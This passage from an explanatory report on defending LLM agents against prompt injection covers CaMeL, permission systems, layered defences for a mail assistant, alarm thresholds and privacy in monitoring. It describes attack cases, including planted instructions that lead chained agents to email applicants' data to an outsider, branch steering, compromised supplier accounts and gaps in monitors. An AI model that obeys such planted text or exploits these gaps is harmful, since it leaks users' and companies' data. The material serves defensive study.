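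The interpreter also tags each piece of data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the tags record where the data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the operator's policies. A policy could forbid sending text from a private email to anyone who isn't allowed to read that email.

An email with planted instructions can therefore change the summary, but it can't add a step that sends a contract, even if the quarantined model follows the instructions completely.

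CaMeL causes some tasks to fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the original results on AgentDojo, where CaMeL completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger performance loss in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, running CaMeL on every agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

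Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL commits to a plan before it reads any data. If a supplier's email refers to an earlier quotation, an ordinary assistant can look it up, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan already includes that step. In some tests, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, so the plan continued with the wrong figures.

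These losses may be larger in ordinary work. In their review of prompt-injection research, Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks where an agent must decide what to do based on what it reads. None combined strong security, high usefulness and low delay. Some defences that control an agent's actions used up to three times as much computation, and some refused complex tasks early.

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

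CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent sends a request to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The database contained a planted instruction. The first agent retrieved the records and the second summarised them, both treating the text as untrusted. The second agent then put the summary in its request to the third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

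Their remedy sends data to the next agent separately from instructions, so that agent's planning model never reads the data. They tested 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the remedy. The remedy lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average in the test with professional tasks.

The averages depend heavily on the older models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. The test also used a fixed set of attacks, so the zero success rate with CaMeL supports the reasoning behind its design but doesn't measure how well it would withstand an adaptive attacker.

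Untrusted text can still influence a choice in the plan. Suppose the employee says, "If the supplier accepts our price, send the contract; otherwise ask for a discount." An attacker who can alter the supplier's message can make the assistant choose the wrong branch without adding a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and their definition of security permits it.

Data can also leak through side effects, such as whether the program stops with an error. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in its own system. CaMeL also does not protect people from false summaries. If a summary contains a thief's bank details, an employee may pay the thief without any help from the assistant.

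### Content or authorisation

Narisetty and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a problem of authorisation. They say detectors fail because they judge what text means, when the operator should decide which actions the text should be allowed to cause. They point out that developers did not bring SQL injection under control by getting better at recognising malicious queries. They also cite Nasr and colleagues' study, in which adaptive attackers defeated twelve defences.

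Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. In one test, using a small open-weight model on part of AgentDojo, it lowered the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to make Progent loosen its rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended system called language models about 15 times as often.

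This is weak evidence that permission systems resist adaptive attackers. The adaptive attack used a single handwritten template, and its disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey it. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge this and add that an attack using only permitted actions might still succeed. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools based on the same approach.

The main reason to keep judging content is that attackers can misuse permitted actions. Users sometimes want outside text to trigger an action, as when an employee tells an assistant to add any meeting requests to the calendar. The assistant needs permission to create events, and an attacker can exploit that permission with a false invitation. A permission system can ask the employee to approve each event, but frequent requests encourage careless approval. The system may also mistake a stranger's text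 for the employee's own instruction if the employee pastes it into a request.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that safeguards had lowered the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without complete protection. Anthropic's newer results are much better, but a missed attack can still do anything the agent's permissions allow, which is a good argument for limiting those permissions rather than relying on detectors alone.

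The usefulness of each approach depends on the task. For an assistant that only summarises mail, a fixed plan removes the most dangerous actions with little loss of function. An assistant that negotiates with suppliers has to act on what they write, so a detector or a person has to judge the content. CaMeL was never intended to stop misleading text. Chrome and Microsoft use both approaches.

### The mail assistant and one planted email

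Suppose the purchasing employee asks for a summary of the supplier's emails and a draft reply. A stranger has sent an email that appears to be about the same order and contains instructions to find a contract and send it out. This version of the assistant has permission to send messages, and the company has installed every layer.

| Layer | If it works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | The software leaves the email out and tells the employee | The planted text enters the context |
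| Marking and training | The model mentions the request without acting on it | The model looks for the contract |
| Permissions | The file store refuses access because the task covers only mail | The contract enters the context |
| Check on the tool call | A critic rejects a message that the employee didn't request | The assistant prepares to send the contract |
| Limits on destinations | The software rejects the unknown address | The message goes to the employee for approval |
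| Human approval | The employee notices the attachment and refuses | The contract leaves the company |
| Monitoring and response | Staff discover the theft and remove the same email from other mailboxes | The attacker can repeat the theft |

The first two failures are harmless if permissions work, because the contract never enters the context. If permissions fail, the contract is still inside the system, and the remaining layers have to keep it from leaving. Once it has left the system, nobody can reliably get it back, and the response can only protect other documents and other employees.

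The classifier and the model read the same email, so wording that fools one may fool the other. The critic has a better chance of noticing the attack because it judges the action without reading the email. The permission rule doesn't judge anything, so persuasive wording can't affect it. But if the company has given the assistant access to all the employee's files, as companies often do for convenience, the rule won't block the attack in this case.

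Now suppose the attacker has taken over the supplier's real account. The address is on the approved list, and the employee asked for a reply to the supplier. So the critic and the destination rule may both pass the message, and the employee may approve it. If the assistant also has legitimate access to the contract, the best remaining chance of catching the leak is a detector that compares the outgoing attachment with a list of protected documents.

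### What happens after an alarm

Some responses to an alarm disrupt the user much more than others. Gemini's software omits a flagged email and answers from the rest, or blocks the whole answer if every source contains malicious instructions. It then shows the user a notice. In Chrome, when the critic vetoes an action, the planning model tries another, and after repeated failures the agent can return control to the user. Prompt Shields leaves the response to the application, and its alerts can also go to a portal where security staff compare them with other alerts.

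A simple calculation shows why each response needs its own threshold. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that a response would prevent, and C its cost when the alarm is false. The response is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose losing the contract would cause 1,000 units of harm. The other costs in this example are also invented.

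| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Minimum probability that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the employee | 1 | 0.1% |
| Hold the email for review | 10 | 1.0% |
| Stop the whole task | 50 | 4.8% |
| Revoke the assistant's access | 500 | 33.3% |

In the earlier example with ten attacks in a million exchanges, when the detector had a 1% false-positive rate, only one alarm in 1,100 was real. Given these harms from false alarms and missed attacks, an alarm wouldn't justify even asking a question. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, one alarm in 57 was real, which would justify holding the email but not stopping the task.

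The calculation assumes that each response prevents all the harm. If employees approve half of the malicious actions they see, asking them prevents only half the harm, and the threshold for asking doubles to about 0.2%. A detector's score also isn't necessarily a probability, so the operator has to estimate how often alarms at that score are real.

Some evidence justifies a drastic response immediately. If someone uses a canary credential, the alarm is almost certainly real, so staff should revoke any real credentials stored with it. A classifier's flag on one email rarely justifies revoking a credential unless it is quick and easy to replace.

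Investigators then need to know what the assistant read, which tools it called and what it sent. They should also look for the same email in other inboxes, because the attempt that raised the alarm may be one of many.

Gavish describes a central policy engine that lets Google's staff respond to attacks faster than they can update a model. They can use it to change rules about tools and links or to block a particular text pattern. Staff also reproduce each new attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, and record it in a catalogue. Other software generates variations of these attacks, some for training the classifiers and some for testing them.

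Retraining needs stronger evidence than a temporary block, because training on unconfirmed alarms could teach a classifier to repeat its mistakes. Testing on generated variations may also make the new classifier look better than it is, because they come from the same process as the variations used for training. Fomin's classifiers did much better in that situation than on unfamiliar data.

### Privacy and monitoring

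Investigators need logs to reconstruct an attack, but a full log of the mail assistant's activity contains employees' questions, suppliers' prices and every document the assistant opened. If stolen, that log can expose more data than the attack did. Monitoring can also expose data while it runs, as MiniMax's did when it opened private links from customers' requests.

Data is safest when the monitor never receives it. Chrome's critic works from a description of each action, and Chrome can withhold content that comes from sites unrelated to the task. Similarly, an operator could log the assistant's attempt to send a contract to an unknown address without storing the contract itself. That record is often enough to raise an alarm, but it may not show which words in an email caused the action.

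For some purposes, an operator can store hashes in place of text, as FINOS suggests for protected documents. This works less well for short items, because someone who steals the hash of a nine-digit account number can recover the number by hashing all one billion possibilities. The operator can prevent this by protecting the hashes with a secret key.

Software can also remove personal details before it saves a record, but it will miss some. Cisco's recogniser found 97.6% of card numbers in one test. At that rate, it would leave 2,400 of every 100,000 card numbers in the log. Names and confidential business information are harder to remove, and removing too much can destroy the evidence an investigator needs.

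Developers can study groups of conversations without having staff read each one. For part of its testing of Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled traffic that its cyber probes had flagged and used a language model to grade it, with what the company calls a privacy-preserving aggregation method. Anthropic doesn't explain the method in its account, so outsiders can't judge how much privacy it preserves. Group statistics help measure false alarms, but an employee can't use them to identify which email caused a leak.

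Keeping records for less time reduces what a thief can take but also limits investigation, because some of Dragos's canary links surfaced weeks or months after the requests. One compromise is to delete routine records quickly and keep flagged ones longer, under tighter access, but the records of any attack that no detector flagged would then be deleted with the routine ones. Canaries in the log store add some protection, since their use can reveal a theft without anyone reading the logs.
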